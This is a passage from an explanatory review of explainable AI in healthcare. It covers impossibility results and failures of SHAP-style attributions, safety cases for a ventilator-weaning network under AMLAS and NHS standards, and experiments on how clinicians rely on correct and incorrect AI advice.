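Averaging over 25 models is sensible for someone who wants to know which features matter in the data, but it is less useful to a hospital that uses only one model. Caraker and colleagues say that SHAP correctly computes the Shapley values of each model. The hospital's feature ranking can be right about its current model and still be out of date after the next software update.

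### What complete and linear scores cannot reveal

People often use feature attributions to predict what a model would do if an input changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for a large family of methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, these predictions can be no better than random guessing.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if, as with integrated gradients, its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

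A model with one feature, lactate, shows the basic problem. Suppose the predicted risk is 30% at a lactate of 4 and averages 10% across the baseline population. Completeness requires lactate's score to be 20 percentage points, whether the risk is still rising at 4 or is falling after a peak at 3. A doctor therefore can't tell from the score whether a slightly higher lactate would raise or lower the prediction.

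Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to any number of features under two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around the patient's value, and some of the baseline population lies outside the range in question.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that range with a simple bent line or surface outside it. Neural networks of moderate size usually are.

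Under these assumptions, for any local behaviour and any score, there is a model that has both. Someone who must decide from the score alone whether the prediction rises or falls therefore faces the limit

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity and specificity are the guaranteed rates of correct answers for the two kinds of model. A rule guaranteed to recognise at least 80% of one kind can be guaranteed to recognise at most 20% of the other, which is no better than random guessing.

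Models trained on real data may behave better than this worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested some on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each, changed one feature at a time, and checked whether the scores had predicted how the network responded. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to chance.

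The scores are still correct as contributions relative to a baseline, but treating them as predictions about changes is a mistake, and it happens in medicine. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival results.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other inputs, beyond what the prediction already shows. Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any smooth function, because its output might change direction immediately after the patient's value. They become informative if the model's slope is known to change only slowly. For example, suppose risk is rising by 5 points per unit of lactate, and that slope can change by at most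 2 points per unit for each further unit of lactate. Then one more unit must add between 4 and 6 points.

SHAP scores are uninformative when decision trees can be any size, but informative when the trees are shallow. Günther and colleagues conclude that the problem is less the explanation methods than the expectation that one local explanation can describe an arbitrarily complicated model. Developers can therefore build a smoother or shallower model, or prove that theirs is smooth enough, and publish that with the explanation.

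The other option is to query the model directly instead of using scores. Bilodeau and colleagues consider testing whether ten pixels of a watermark affect an X-ray model. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are guaranteed to detect a 1% change in the output more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms, provided the output never changes faster than the input. That is a lot of runs for one question, but a computer can do them.

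### Can Shapley scores put the wrong feature first?

Other critics argue that Shapley scores can mislead even about the prediction being explained. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) showed that an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a small example with two yes-or-no features.

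| A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The top row is the input being explained. When A is 1, the output is 1 regardless of B, so the critics call A relevant and B irrelevant. Yet A's Shapley score is 0 and B's is 0.25.

The average output is 0.75 if all four rows are equally likely. Learning A first raises it to 1, a gain of 0.25. Learning B first raises it to 1.25, and learning A after that lowers it to 1, a loss of 0.25. A's gain and loss average 0. B adds 0.5 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, which averages 0.25.

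Defenders could call the example contrived. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) acknowledges that the early examples might be rare and that they treated classes as numbers. Létoffé and colleagues have since produced the same failure in a continuous model whose output never changes abruptly. The failure is therefore not limited to models with abrupt changes in output, but this result doesn't show how often it occurs in practice.

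A successful paper doesn't show that its SHAP scores were correct. Létoffé and colleagues quote another defence of SHAP, that it has contributed to many discoveries published in leading journals, and rightly answer that "rigor cannot be established by popularity".

A better defence is that the scores are meant only to divide up the 0.25 by which this output exceeds the average, and they do so correctly. The SHAP interaction values mentioned earlier would also expose the cancellation, with 0.25 for A alone, 0.5 for B alone and −0.5 for the combination. But a doctor who reads "A: 0" on a bar chart will probably conclude that A didn't matter, and *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) agrees that it is unclear in what sense these scores measure importance.

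The critics would keep Shapley values. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the problem to SHAP's choice of v, the model's average output when only some of the features are known. It proposes setting v to 1 if the known features guarantee the prediction and to 0 otherwise. In the example, A then scores 1 and B scores 0.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the top features under the two definitions on eleven datasets. The average overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0 for handwritten digits to 0.84 for a small dataset of iris flowers. They see essentially no correlation, a conclusion that is too sweeping for the smaller datasets.

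The new scores don't show whether a feature pushed the prediction up or down, and for a numerical output someone must decide how large a change counts. For complex models, the software checks the guarantee only against a sample of cases, so it may not hold for every possible patient.

### What an auditor needs to see

A supplier can build a model that produces reassuring explanations, so an auditor cannot rely on the supplier's explanations alone. Collecting more explanations may not help. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies an auditor who sees only a set of cases, with the model's prediction and explanation for each. A local explanation, such as one from LIME, is meant to describe the model in a small region around one case, so the auditor has to find other cases in that region and check whether the explanation fits the model's predictions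 for them.

When a model uses many features, hardly any cases fall inside the region that a local explanation covers. If a region includes half of all patients on each of 20 unrelated features, only about one patient in a million falls inside it on all 20. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases an auditor needs grows as the regions shrink, and conclude that auditors of complex models need access to the model itself. Their proof doesn't cover SHAP, which has no clear region to check.

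Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attributions. Combined with the evidence above, it suggests that an evaluator should report the following before using an explanation as evidence:

- the exact model version, the output explained (such as a probability or an alarm), and what counts as a feature
- the baseline, how the method removes features, and any strong correlations between them
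- the number of samples, and how much the scores vary between runs and after retraining
- the results of a weight-randomisation check, a stability test and at least one faithfulness test, including how that test replaced deleted features
- whether the method found a planted fault similar to the one that matters
- who ran the tests, and what access they had to the model

The evaluator should also state the claim that the explanation is meant to support, and test that claim directly where possible. If the claim is that a ventilator model ignores a patient's recorded ethnicity, a low SHAP score for ethnicity is weak evidence. A better test is to change the ethnicity in many patients' records, leave everything else the same, and report how often and by how much the prediction changes.

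## What can explanations add to a safety case?

A safety case links each claim about a system's safety to evidence. An explanation can support some of these claims, for example that a network relies on the measurements doctors would use. Jia and colleagues tried this with a network that predicts when patients can come off a ventilator. They concluded that explanations are valuable evidence but cannot establish safety by themselves.

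### From hazards to a safety case

Safety engineers start with hazards, which are situations that could lead to harm if uncontrolled. *Embracing Machine Learning in Safety Assurance in Healthcare* (Jia, 2021) gives the example of a pump that delivers a drug at the wrong rate. Engineers ask what would happen if the rate were too high, and a clinician might answer that the patient's heartbeat could become irregular. The engineers then work backwards to possible causes, such as a nurse entering the wrong rate. They also work forwards from individual faults, such as a blocked line, to their effects. This forward method, called failure modes and effects analysis, can reveal hazards that the backward search missed.

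Engineers rate the risk of each hazard by the likelihood and severity of the harm. If the risk is too high, they write a derived safety requirement to make the hazard less likely or limit the damage. Jia did this for a model that recommends doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. One hazard was a sudden change in dose, and Jia modified the model to address it.

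Verification checks that a system meets its written requirements, and validation checks that it does what its users need. Suppose the requirements limit a pump's rate. Tests can verify that the pump stays within the limit, but if the limit is too high for children, the pump still fails validation for a children's ward.

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the UK formally introduced safety cases for the nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers should begin the safety case when development starts and keep it up to date until the system is retired. If they write it only to approve decisions already made, critics call the result "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that tests before release are only part of the argument for its safety.

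Engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Each claim, called a goal, goes in a rectangle, and smaller goals branch off below it. A strategy box shows how the engineers divided a goal. The lowest goals lead to circles that refer to evidence, such as a test report. Other boxes record the context, such as the ward where the system will run. A small diamond marks an unfinished part of the argument, so a reviewer can find the gaps quickly. The reviewer still has to judge whether the evidence is strong enough.

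### The stages of AMLAS

AMLAS, which supplied the earlier example of a requirement for boxes around pedestrians, adapts this process to components built with machine learning. It has six stages:

1. **Scoping.** Engineers decide which of the whole system's safety requirements the component must meet, given its surroundings and the people or other parts that could catch its errors.
2. **Safety requirements.** They translate these into properties they can measure in a model, always including performance and robustness.
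3. **Data management.** They specify what the data must contain, collect the data and check them.
4. **Model learning.** They train a model and justify how they did it.
5. **Model verification.** They test the model against its safety requirements on data kept apart from development.
6. **Model deployment.** They build the model into the system and test it in realistic scenarios.

Each stage produces part of the safety argument, and engineers who find a problem at one stage may have to return to an earlier one. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for the machine-learning component of a pedestrian emergency-braking system, counts 34 pieces of safety evidence in the full process.

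Much of the difficulty is in the second stage, which turns requirements for the system into requirements for the model. For example, a car may need to identify pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres away. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* suggests requirements such as detecting people with an accuracy of at least 0.93, in all the lighting the car will meet and whatever a person's pose. The third stage is to check whether the data can produce such a model. The guidance cites a model for acute kidney failure whose training data were 93.6% male, although doctors would use it for women too. A requirement for balanced data would have exposed the problem before training.

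AMLAS treats interpretability as optional, a "soft constraint" that can be a safety requirement only if engineers can link it clearly to a safety outcome. Wanting to make a model more acceptable to doctors would not be enough. A requirement that an alarm display the readings that triggered it, so that a nurse can spot a faulty sensor, would probably qualify. Engineers could test this by feeding in false readings and counting how many the nurses catch.

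The 2023 NHS guidance *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* recommends considering explainability case by case, with clinicians helping to define the requirement. It also warns that high accuracy is not the same as safety. A model can score well overall and still miss a rare condition that hardly appears in its data.

### Where an explanation can serve as evidence

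Jia and colleagues see little role for explanations in checking that the software is built correctly or gives the same output for the same input, which ordinary software engineering can do. They see a larger role in clinical validation, where they set two objectives. Clinical association means evidence supports the link between the model's output and the patient's condition. Robustness means the model can tell conditions apart without relying too much on one feature.

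They match explainability methods to each stage of a model's life:

| Stage | Methods | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | Prototypes | Understanding what a large dataset contains |
| Choice of algorithm | Interpretable models | Weighing readability against performance |
| Training | Influential instances, adversarial examples | Finding faulty records, making the model more robust |
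| Validation | Average feature attributions, counterfactuals | Supporting clinical association and robustness |
| Use | Local feature attributions, counterfactuals | Helping a clinician judge one prediction |

For clinical association, the team prefers feature attributions to if-then rules. Machine learning is most useful where doctors have no agreed rules, and in those cases they can more easily agree on which factors matter. This reason is practical, since attributions make approval easier, but agreement about the factors doesn't show that the model combines them correctly.

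The team also represents safety as a hexagon with six axes: performance, robustness, explainability, data management, the human-machine interface and other controls. The area enclosed by a system's scores gives a rough impression of its safety. Jia and colleagues call this a heuristic, and it should be used only as one, because the area depends on the order of the axes. A system that scores 0.2 on two axes and 1 on the other four fills 57% of the hexagon if the two weak axes are neighbours and 47% if they are not. A good explainability score could also offset poor robustness in the total area, but no hospital should accept poor robustness in exchange for explainability.

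### The ventilator study: choosing and training a network

A patient who comes off a ventilator too early may need the breathing tube put back, sometimes urgently. A patient who stays on too long suffers discomfort and a continued risk of pneumonia. Jia and colleagues reduced this to one safety requirement: "prediction of readiness for extubation is timely". (Extubation is the removal of the tube.)

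They trained several models for the one-hour prediction described earlier, using MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records. A convolutional neural network had an AUC of 0.923, compared with 0.827 for logistic regression and 0.808 for a decision tree. The team chose the convolutional network and planned to explain it afterwards.

A gap of almost 0.1 is a serious argument for the opaque model, since a less accurate one could harm more patients. But the comparison leaves out additive models, which were the strongest readable models in several of the studies described earlier. A random forest also scored only 0.748, well below a single decision tree. Forests usually do better than single trees, so the alternatives may have needed more tuning.

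The team then had to decide how to handle failed extubations, in which patients needed the tube again within 48 hours. Some medical literature suggests that removing the tube too early can cause these failures. If so, the network would learn from the records to classify patients as ready when they were not.

The researchers trained one network without the patients whose extubations had failed and another with them. Overall accuracy changed only slightly. They then picked a test patient on whom the two networks disagreed. The first network correctly predicted that this patient should stay on the ventilator, while the second predicted that the patient was ready to come off it.

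The team used influence functions to estimate which training cases had helped or harmed the second network's prediction. Three of the 15 most harmful cases were failed extubations. Among the most influential failed extubations, more were harmful than helpful. The team therefore excluded all of them from training.

The explanation was a good way to follow up a medical suspicion, but it is weak evidence for the choice of network. Three out of 15 is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all the training cases were failed extubations. The chosen network was also right about this test patient, and there may be others that only the rejected network got right. Comparing both networks' errors across all test patients would be more convincing.

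Even if these patients are excluded from training, the network will still be used on them, because nobody knows in advance whose extubation will fail. A wrong "ready" is also most dangerous for these patients, so the safety case needs the network's error rate for them in particular.

### Comparing the network with clinical checklists

The team used DeepLIFT to score the network's 25 features, and averaged the scores over the whole dataset. The reference input had the lowest recorded value of every feature. These were the five highest-ranked features:

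1. how sedated or agitated the patient is
2. the share of oxygen in the air supplied
3. the ventilator's mode
4. the peak pressure as the patient breathes in
5. the pressure the ventilator keeps in the lungs between breaths, known as PEEP

Age, gender and ethnicity scored near zero.

Jia and colleagues compared this ranking with a published checklist for taking patients off ventilators. The first item on the checklist is whether the patient is "cooperative and pain free", which fits the top-ranked feature. The checklist also includes oxygen and PEEP. Clinicians they consulted agreed that the ranking made sense.

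This can catch obvious faults. If the network had relied mainly on the patient's admission number, the ranking would probably have revealed it. But a network with a plausible ranking can still make unsafe predictions. Suppose someone lowers the network's log-odds of needing ventilation by the same amount for every patient, so that it predicts earlier that each one is ready to come off the ventilator. DeepLIFT scores for the log-odds measure differences from the reference, so the constant cancels and every score stays the same. The ranking would still match the checklist, but more patients would have their tubes removed too early.

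The network may also match the checklist partly because it detects that staff have already decided to remove the tube. Staff choose the oxygen level, the ventilator's mode and the PEEP, and they usually reduce support as they prepare for removal. If the network is relying on these changes, it would agree with clinical practice but give little help to a doctor who was still undecided. Developers could check this by measuring its accuracy only on patients whose settings staff have not yet changed.

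The reference combines the lowest blood pressure, heart rate and oxygen level in the dataset, which together would describe a patient close to death. A more typical reference might also change the ranking. Averaging could hide an effect if the scores keep their signs. If greater age made half the patients look more ready and the other half less ready, its average score could be zero.

### Testing robustness with counterfactuals

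To study robustness, the team took a 78-year-old woman for whom the network gave a score of 0.93. A score above 0.5 means that ventilation should continue. They used DiCE to find changes that would bring her score below 0.5, without altering fixed facts such as her age. Two of the three counterfactuals changed five features each:

| Input | Patient | Counterfactual A | Counterfactual B |
|---|---|---|---|
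| PEEP | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Trial of breathing unaided | No result | Completed | Completed |
| Ventilator mode | CMV/assist | PCV+ | SIMV/PSV |
| Breaths per minute | 24 | 26 | 24 |
| Oxygen pressure in arteries | 124 | 108 | 124 |
| Oxygen saturation | 98 | 98 | 96 |
| Volume of each breath | 541 | 541 | 560 |
| Network's score | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.36 |

The remaining counterfactual changed nine features and lowered the score to 0.17. Jia and colleagues conclude that at least five features must change, "showing robustness for this instance".

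That conclusion is too strong, because DiCE doesn't check every possible change. Let d be the distance from the patient to a counterfactual that the search has found, and d* the distance to the nearest one that exists. The search proves only that

d* ≤ d

A counterfactual found by search gives an upper limit on how far a patient is from a different prediction, while a proof of robustness needs a lower limit. A very close counterfactual proves that the prediction is fragile, but a distant one doesn't prove that it is robust, because the search may have missed a closer one.

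Both counterfactuals in the table lower the PEEP, complete the breathing trial and change the ventilator's mode. The other two changes in counterfactual B are tiny: two points of oxygen saturation and about 4% more air per breath. The three shared changes might be enough to change the network's prediction, and the completed trial might even be enough alone. The researchers could find out by running the network on a few more versions of the same patient's data.

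To prove robustness, engineers would have to show that no input within a given distance changes the prediction. Jia and colleagues say that formal methods can prove this mathematically, and that some tools can handle networks with millions of neurons. Engineers would still need medical judgement to choose the distance, because a faulty sensor shouldn't change the prediction but a completed breathing trial probably should. Ignoring the trial would make a network less safe, even though its predictions would be more stable.

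The team acknowledges that one patient is not enough and proposes calculating a robustness score from many. This would show more clearly where the network is fragile. But if the distances all came from searches like this one, the score would still be based on upper limits.

### How the evidence fits into the safety argument

Jia and colleagues put their results into a partial safety argument in GSN. At the top is the claim that the network meets the requirement for timely predictions. They divide this claim according to the stages of development:

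| Claim | Evidence offered | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| The data are suitable | None in this part of the study | Left undeveloped |
| The choice of algorithm weighs performance and explainability | Comparison of AUCs | No additive model |
| Training reflects the safety requirement | Influential instances | Choice of training settings |
| The software is built correctly | None in this part of the study | Left undeveloped |
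| Performance is good enough | Comparison of AUCs | No measure of timeliness |
| The network is robust | Counterfactuals | One patient, no lower limit |
| The clinical association is valid | DeepLIFT ranking, checklist, clinicians' opinions | Other reasons for the match |

The paper itself marks several of these gaps. It also includes separate claims that DeepLIFT and DiCE were reasonable choices, with reasons for each. This is good practice because it lets a reviewer challenge the method as well as the result.

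The most important gap is in the top-level requirement that predictions be timely, because nobody has defined how early or late a prediction may be. The AUC measures how well the network ranks cases, so it would stay the same if the network predicted readiness too early for every patient. Following AMLAS, the team could limit the share of patients for whom the network predicts readiness more than a certain number of hours too early. It could then test, without using explanations, whether the network meets that limit.

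Jia and colleagues say their evidence does not justify using the network on patients, and that clinical trials will often be necessary. No hospital had used the network when they wrote. They leave clinicians to judge whether the behaviour an explanation describes is acceptable.

The safety argument applies to only one version of the network. The team notes that developers need to produce new explanations whenever they update a model. This could be difficult for hospitals that depend on a supplier. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an outside company may change a model in ways the system owner cannot control. An old chart could then stay in the safety case after the model it describes is no longer in use.

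### Two accurate networks that relied on different features

An earlier comparison by McDermid and colleagues makes a stronger case for explanations. Their ventilator networks were a convolutional network, which was 86.5% accurate, and a deep neural network, which was 87.1% accurate. Both had AUCs of 0.93 to 0.94. (The later study by Jia and colleagues also lists a second neural network, but with an AUC of only 0.784, so its result should not be read as a result for this one.)

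The deep network and the convolutional network were almost equally accurate. DeepLIFT showed that both gave high importance to the patient's alertness, but the deep network gave more importance to age and gender. The convolutional network relied more on features that clinicians would normally consider, such as the depth of the patient's breaths and the ventilator's mode.

McDermid and colleagues warn against concluding that the convolutional network is less biased. Ignoring gender does not remove bias that enters through other features, as in the heart-attack model, and it can make bias worse. Age may also be medically relevant. Because of the explanations, a regulator now knows to ask why the deep network uses gender and whether its errors differ between men and women. The developers can answer the second question by counting errors in each group.

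Here the explanation showed a difference between two models that the usual tests could not separate, and it led to a question that can be answered with data. The evidence is sufficient for this role, which is much more modest than proving either model safe.

### Arguing that an explanation is good enough

Several proposals would make explanations, or the understanding they should produce, a fixed part of safety work. So far, these proposals are supported by worked examples but not by results from live use.

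Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, offer a reusable GSN argument. Its top claim is that a given model is sufficiently interpretable in a given context, and the developers fill in the details. They must then support three smaller claims:

- **Right method.** The explanation covers the right thing and is faithful enough to the model.
- **Right context.** It reaches the right people, at the right time and in the right setting.
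- **Right format.** Those people can understand it.

Developers first have to say why they need an explanation. *Interpretability requirements*, Ward's guidance for the University of York, contrasts a project that must explain accidents afterwards for legal reasons with one that cannot allow an accident to happen. The second project needs a model whose future behaviour people can predict, so an explanation of past predictions would not be enough.

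Ward and Habli apply the pattern to a DeepMind system for diagnosing eye disease. One network turns a scan of the retina into a map of its tissues. A second network uses the map to suggest a diagnosis and how urgently the patient needs a referral. Eye specialists reason in a similar order, and they can see the map alongside each diagnosis. Ward and Habli therefore argue that the system's overall logic is transparent, even though neither network is.

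They call this explanation faithful by definition because the map is what passes from one network to the other. That is correct, and a specialist can check the map against the scan. But the second network could still draw a bad conclusion from a perfect map, and the map would not show why. The pattern helps because it makes the developers state exactly what they claim to have explained. A reviewer can then see that the claim covers the system's structure but not the reasoning inside each network.

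Ward and Habli worked through this example on paper, using DeepMind's published description. They left testing the pattern with developers for future work.

### Explanation checkpoints in NHS safety files

The NHS has two safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for organisations that deploy it. The standards require a hazard log, a clinical safety case and monitoring after release. In *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, Gigiu (2025) notes that neither standard defines how to provide evidence about a model's reasoning. Gigiu proposes adding explanations to the existing files at five points: hazard identification, validation, clinical evaluation, risk control and monitoring.

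For example, SHAP scores for a simulated sepsis alarm suggest that the model relies too much on age and white cell count, and too little on lactate and breathing rate. The safety team records a new hazard, that the alarm could miss patients with unusual symptoms. After the developers add data and retrain the model, the SHAP scores look more balanced. The safety team files the new scores as evidence and plans to check later whether they drift.

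The first step is sensible, since an odd ranking is a good reason to look for a hazard. The evidence that the developers fixed the hazard is weaker. The hazard was missed patients, so the file should report how many patients with unusual symptoms the alarm missed before and after retraining. If developers retrain until the SHAP chart looks right, the chart is no longer an independent check.

Monitoring has a similar problem, because SHAP scores can shift without the model becoming less safe. The hospital may be admitting different patients, or a retrained model may have switched between two correlated features. When the scores shift, staff should therefore check the alarm's errors before deciding whether to repair it.

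Gigiu describes explanations as "corroborative rather than conclusive" and says they should not replace tests of performance, bias and safety. The framework had not been trialled in a working NHS service, and the paper suggests a pilot.

### Building explanations into nuclear robots

Engineers can also design a system so that its decisions are easier to explain. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* proposes this for robots such as a rover that patrols drums of nuclear waste and measures radiation. It recommends that designers find out early what each audience needs to know, and in what detail. In an emergency, for example, a long explanation could use up time the operator needs to prevent an accident.

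In one rover design, neural networks do limited jobs such as recognising objects, while a separate program that follows explicit logical rules chooses where the rover goes. The program stores the information behind each choice, so if an operator asks why the rover went to point C instead of point B, the system can report that its sensors detected an obstacle on the way to B.

An inspector can also ask why the rover cannot go to a point too close to a drum. The program tries out the instruction without moving the rover and reports which rule prevents it. This kind of query is much closer to a safety test than a feature ranking, because the inspector can try many forbidden instructions and check that the program rejects each one. Engineers can also use a tool called a model checker to prove that the program's decisions always have certain properties.

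These checks cover the decision rules but not everything the rules depend on. If a neural network misjudges where a drum is, the program may follow its rules perfectly and still cause a collision. The explanation would then correctly report that the program acted on a wrong location, which would help an investigator but not prevent the collision. The system had not yet been built, and an earlier stakeholder study by the same researchers did not test whether this design gives people the explanations they want.

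### Does the person who approves the system understand it?

The person who signs a safety case may not understand the explanations in it, even if they are good. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) raises this concern about decisions to train or release the most advanced AI models. Developers work under time pressure, and AI can now write safety documents that look coherent even if no human understands the system.

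They propose two additions. The first, an Understanding Basis, explains why the available understanding is good enough for the decision. It has to list the simplifications in the safety case and argue that each is "true enough". In the ventilator case, one such simplification would be using average scores to describe a network that may treat each patient differently.

The second addition is a Personal Understanding Statement, in which decision-makers claim that they understand enough to decide. They must show that they can explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise. These abilities apply to the system in its setting, the safety argument, the decision and how it has been framed. Decision-makers also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters.

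To check whether a hospital manager understands the DeepLIFT ranking for the ventilator network, an examiner might ask what would happen to the ranking if the network classified every patient as ready too soon. The ranking might not change at all, so a manager who expected it to expose the problem would be relying on it for something it cannot do.

Barrett and colleagues tried their method on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots working near people. They found that looking for gaps in understanding led them to change both the system and its safety argument. They also wrote tests for decision-makers, but nobody has taken them yet, so it is unknown whether the tests can distinguish people who understand a safety case from those who have only learned to talk about it.

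## Do explanations help clinicians catch a model's errors?

Clinical decision support systems leave the final decision to a clinician, partly so that the clinician can catch the model's mistakes. Explanations help with this only if they make clinicians more likely to accept correct advice and less likely to accept wrong advice. Some experiments have found that explanations increase acceptance of correct advice, but there is little good evidence that they reduce acceptance of wrong advice.

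### Two measures of reliance

A heat map can change how often clinicians accept a model's advice without helping them tell good advice from bad. If it makes every prediction more convincing, clinicians will reject less of the correct advice but also accept more of the wrong advice, which is over-reliance. A confusing heat map could lead them to reject more of both.

Researchers can test for this by asking for a diagnosis, showing the AI's advice and then asking again. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, use two rates:

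relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after correct advice / all wrong first answers followed by correct advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept after wrong advice / all right first answers followed by wrong advice

A doctor who always follows the AI accepts 100% of its correct advice and rejects 0% of its wrong advice. One who always ignores it scores 0% and 100%, and one who follows it at random half the time scores 50% on both rates. A high score on one rate therefore means little without the other. If the two add up to well over 100%, the doctor is probably distinguishing good advice from bad.

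Küper and colleagues measured these rates in 223 dermatologists, who rated 24 sets of skin images on a scale from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). The AI gave no explanations, and the researchers made it wrong in five of the 24 cases. They told the dermatologists that it was 80% accurate.

| First answer | AI's advice | Cases | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | 1,384 | 139 (10%) |
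| Right | Wrong | 569 | 487 (86%) |
| Right | Correct | 2,853 | 2,847 (99.8%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 546 | 3 (0.5%) |

The dermatologists rarely changed their minds. Their accuracy rose from about 64% to 65%, although following the AI every time would have given them 79%. The 86% in the second row mostly reflects the same reluctance to change, rather than good judgement.

The two rates add up to only 96%, so the doctors appear to have followed wrong advice slightly more readily than correct advice. This may be due to the scoring, which counted any answer between 41 and 60 as wrong. On a benign lesion, a doctor who moved from 35 to 45 after wrong advice went from a right answer to a wrong one, while a doctor who moved from 65 to 45 after correct advice was still marked wrong. Küper and colleagues also measured how far doctors moved towards the advice, and found slightly larger moves when it was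 correct.

### Why average accuracy, trust and preferences can mislead

An explanation can raise average accuracy just by making people follow the AI more. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Each person saw 12 pictures, and the AI classified ten of them correctly. Some people saw only the AI's prediction and confidence, while others also saw similar pictures with the same label as the prediction.

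| Change in accuracy | Prediction only | With similar pictures |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | +8.6 points | +10.9 points |
| AI wrong | −14.6 points | −17.0 points |
| Average | +4.8 points | +6.3 points |

The similar pictures look better on average because the AI was right five times out of six. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right only half the time, the advantage would disappear. Written explanations from a language model produced the largest gains and the largest losses. The differences in overall accuracy between types of explanation were not statistically significant, so the example mainly shows that an average can hide over-reliance.

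In the study by Küper and colleagues, dermatologists who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow its advice, whether it was right or wrong. In an experiment by Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), explanations raised dermatologists' trust and confidence compared with predictions alone but did not significantly improve their accuracy.

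Ratings of usefulness are no better as evidence, because how much people like an explanation may not reflect whether they use it. Yet researchers often rely on people's own reports. Of the 140 studies reviewed in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), 57 measured trust, and 41 of those did so mainly by asking participants about it.

Some experiments could not have found over-reliance because they showed clinicians only correct advice. Two examples are *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* and *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023). Such experiments can show that explanations encourage people to accept correct advice, but the same explanations might also make wrong advice more persuasive.

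### How physicians treat wrong advice that comes without an explanation

Physicians can follow a wrong AI even when they have the evidence to correct it. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments with 223 physicians in total (a different group from the 223 dermatologists above). Each physician treated 60 fictional patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients highly sensitive to a drug and the rest less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless.

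In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether that patient recovered. At the end, they rated how effective the drug was for each group.

| | Highly sensitive | Less sensitive | Correct rating |
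|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' average rating for the less sensitive group was almost exactly right, but in the other group the label made a moderately good drug look better than it was. In the second experiment, both ratings were far too high. The AI can't be the only cause, because people often credit a treatment when most patients would have recovered anyway. But the 20-point gap between the groups must come from the labels, because the groups differed in no other way.

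The experiment was artificial because the physicians had no medical history or knowledge of the disease to check the label against, and nobody told them whether the AI had been tested. The experiment also shows a limit of explanations, since a feature attribution might correctly describe why the AI labelled a patient highly sensitive without revealing that the label had no predictive value. A table of recovery rates for the two groups would have shown this.

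Physicians did much better in a task where they could use their training. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians advice on six difficult cases of sepsis. The advice was often poor, and following it every time would have produced the best treatment in only 31.8% of decisions. Physicians who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 42.9% for those who saw less prescriptive advice.

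The researchers think even weak advice prompted physicians to reconsider their assessments. The 31.8% figure is for the AI, not unaided physicians, so this comparison doesn't show that the advice helped. It does show that physicians can reject bad recommendations or improve on them.

### Heat maps and wrong diagnoses

The best-known test of whether explanations expose a faulty model is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues. They gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure, including chest X-rays, and asked about three possible causes. Some clinicians saw only the AI's predictions, while others also saw heat maps of the X-ray regions that supposedly influenced those predictions.

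The researchers deliberately biased some of the AI's predictions, for example towards pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The heat maps for these cases highlighted irrelevant regions, so an attentive clinician had a chance to notice the problem.

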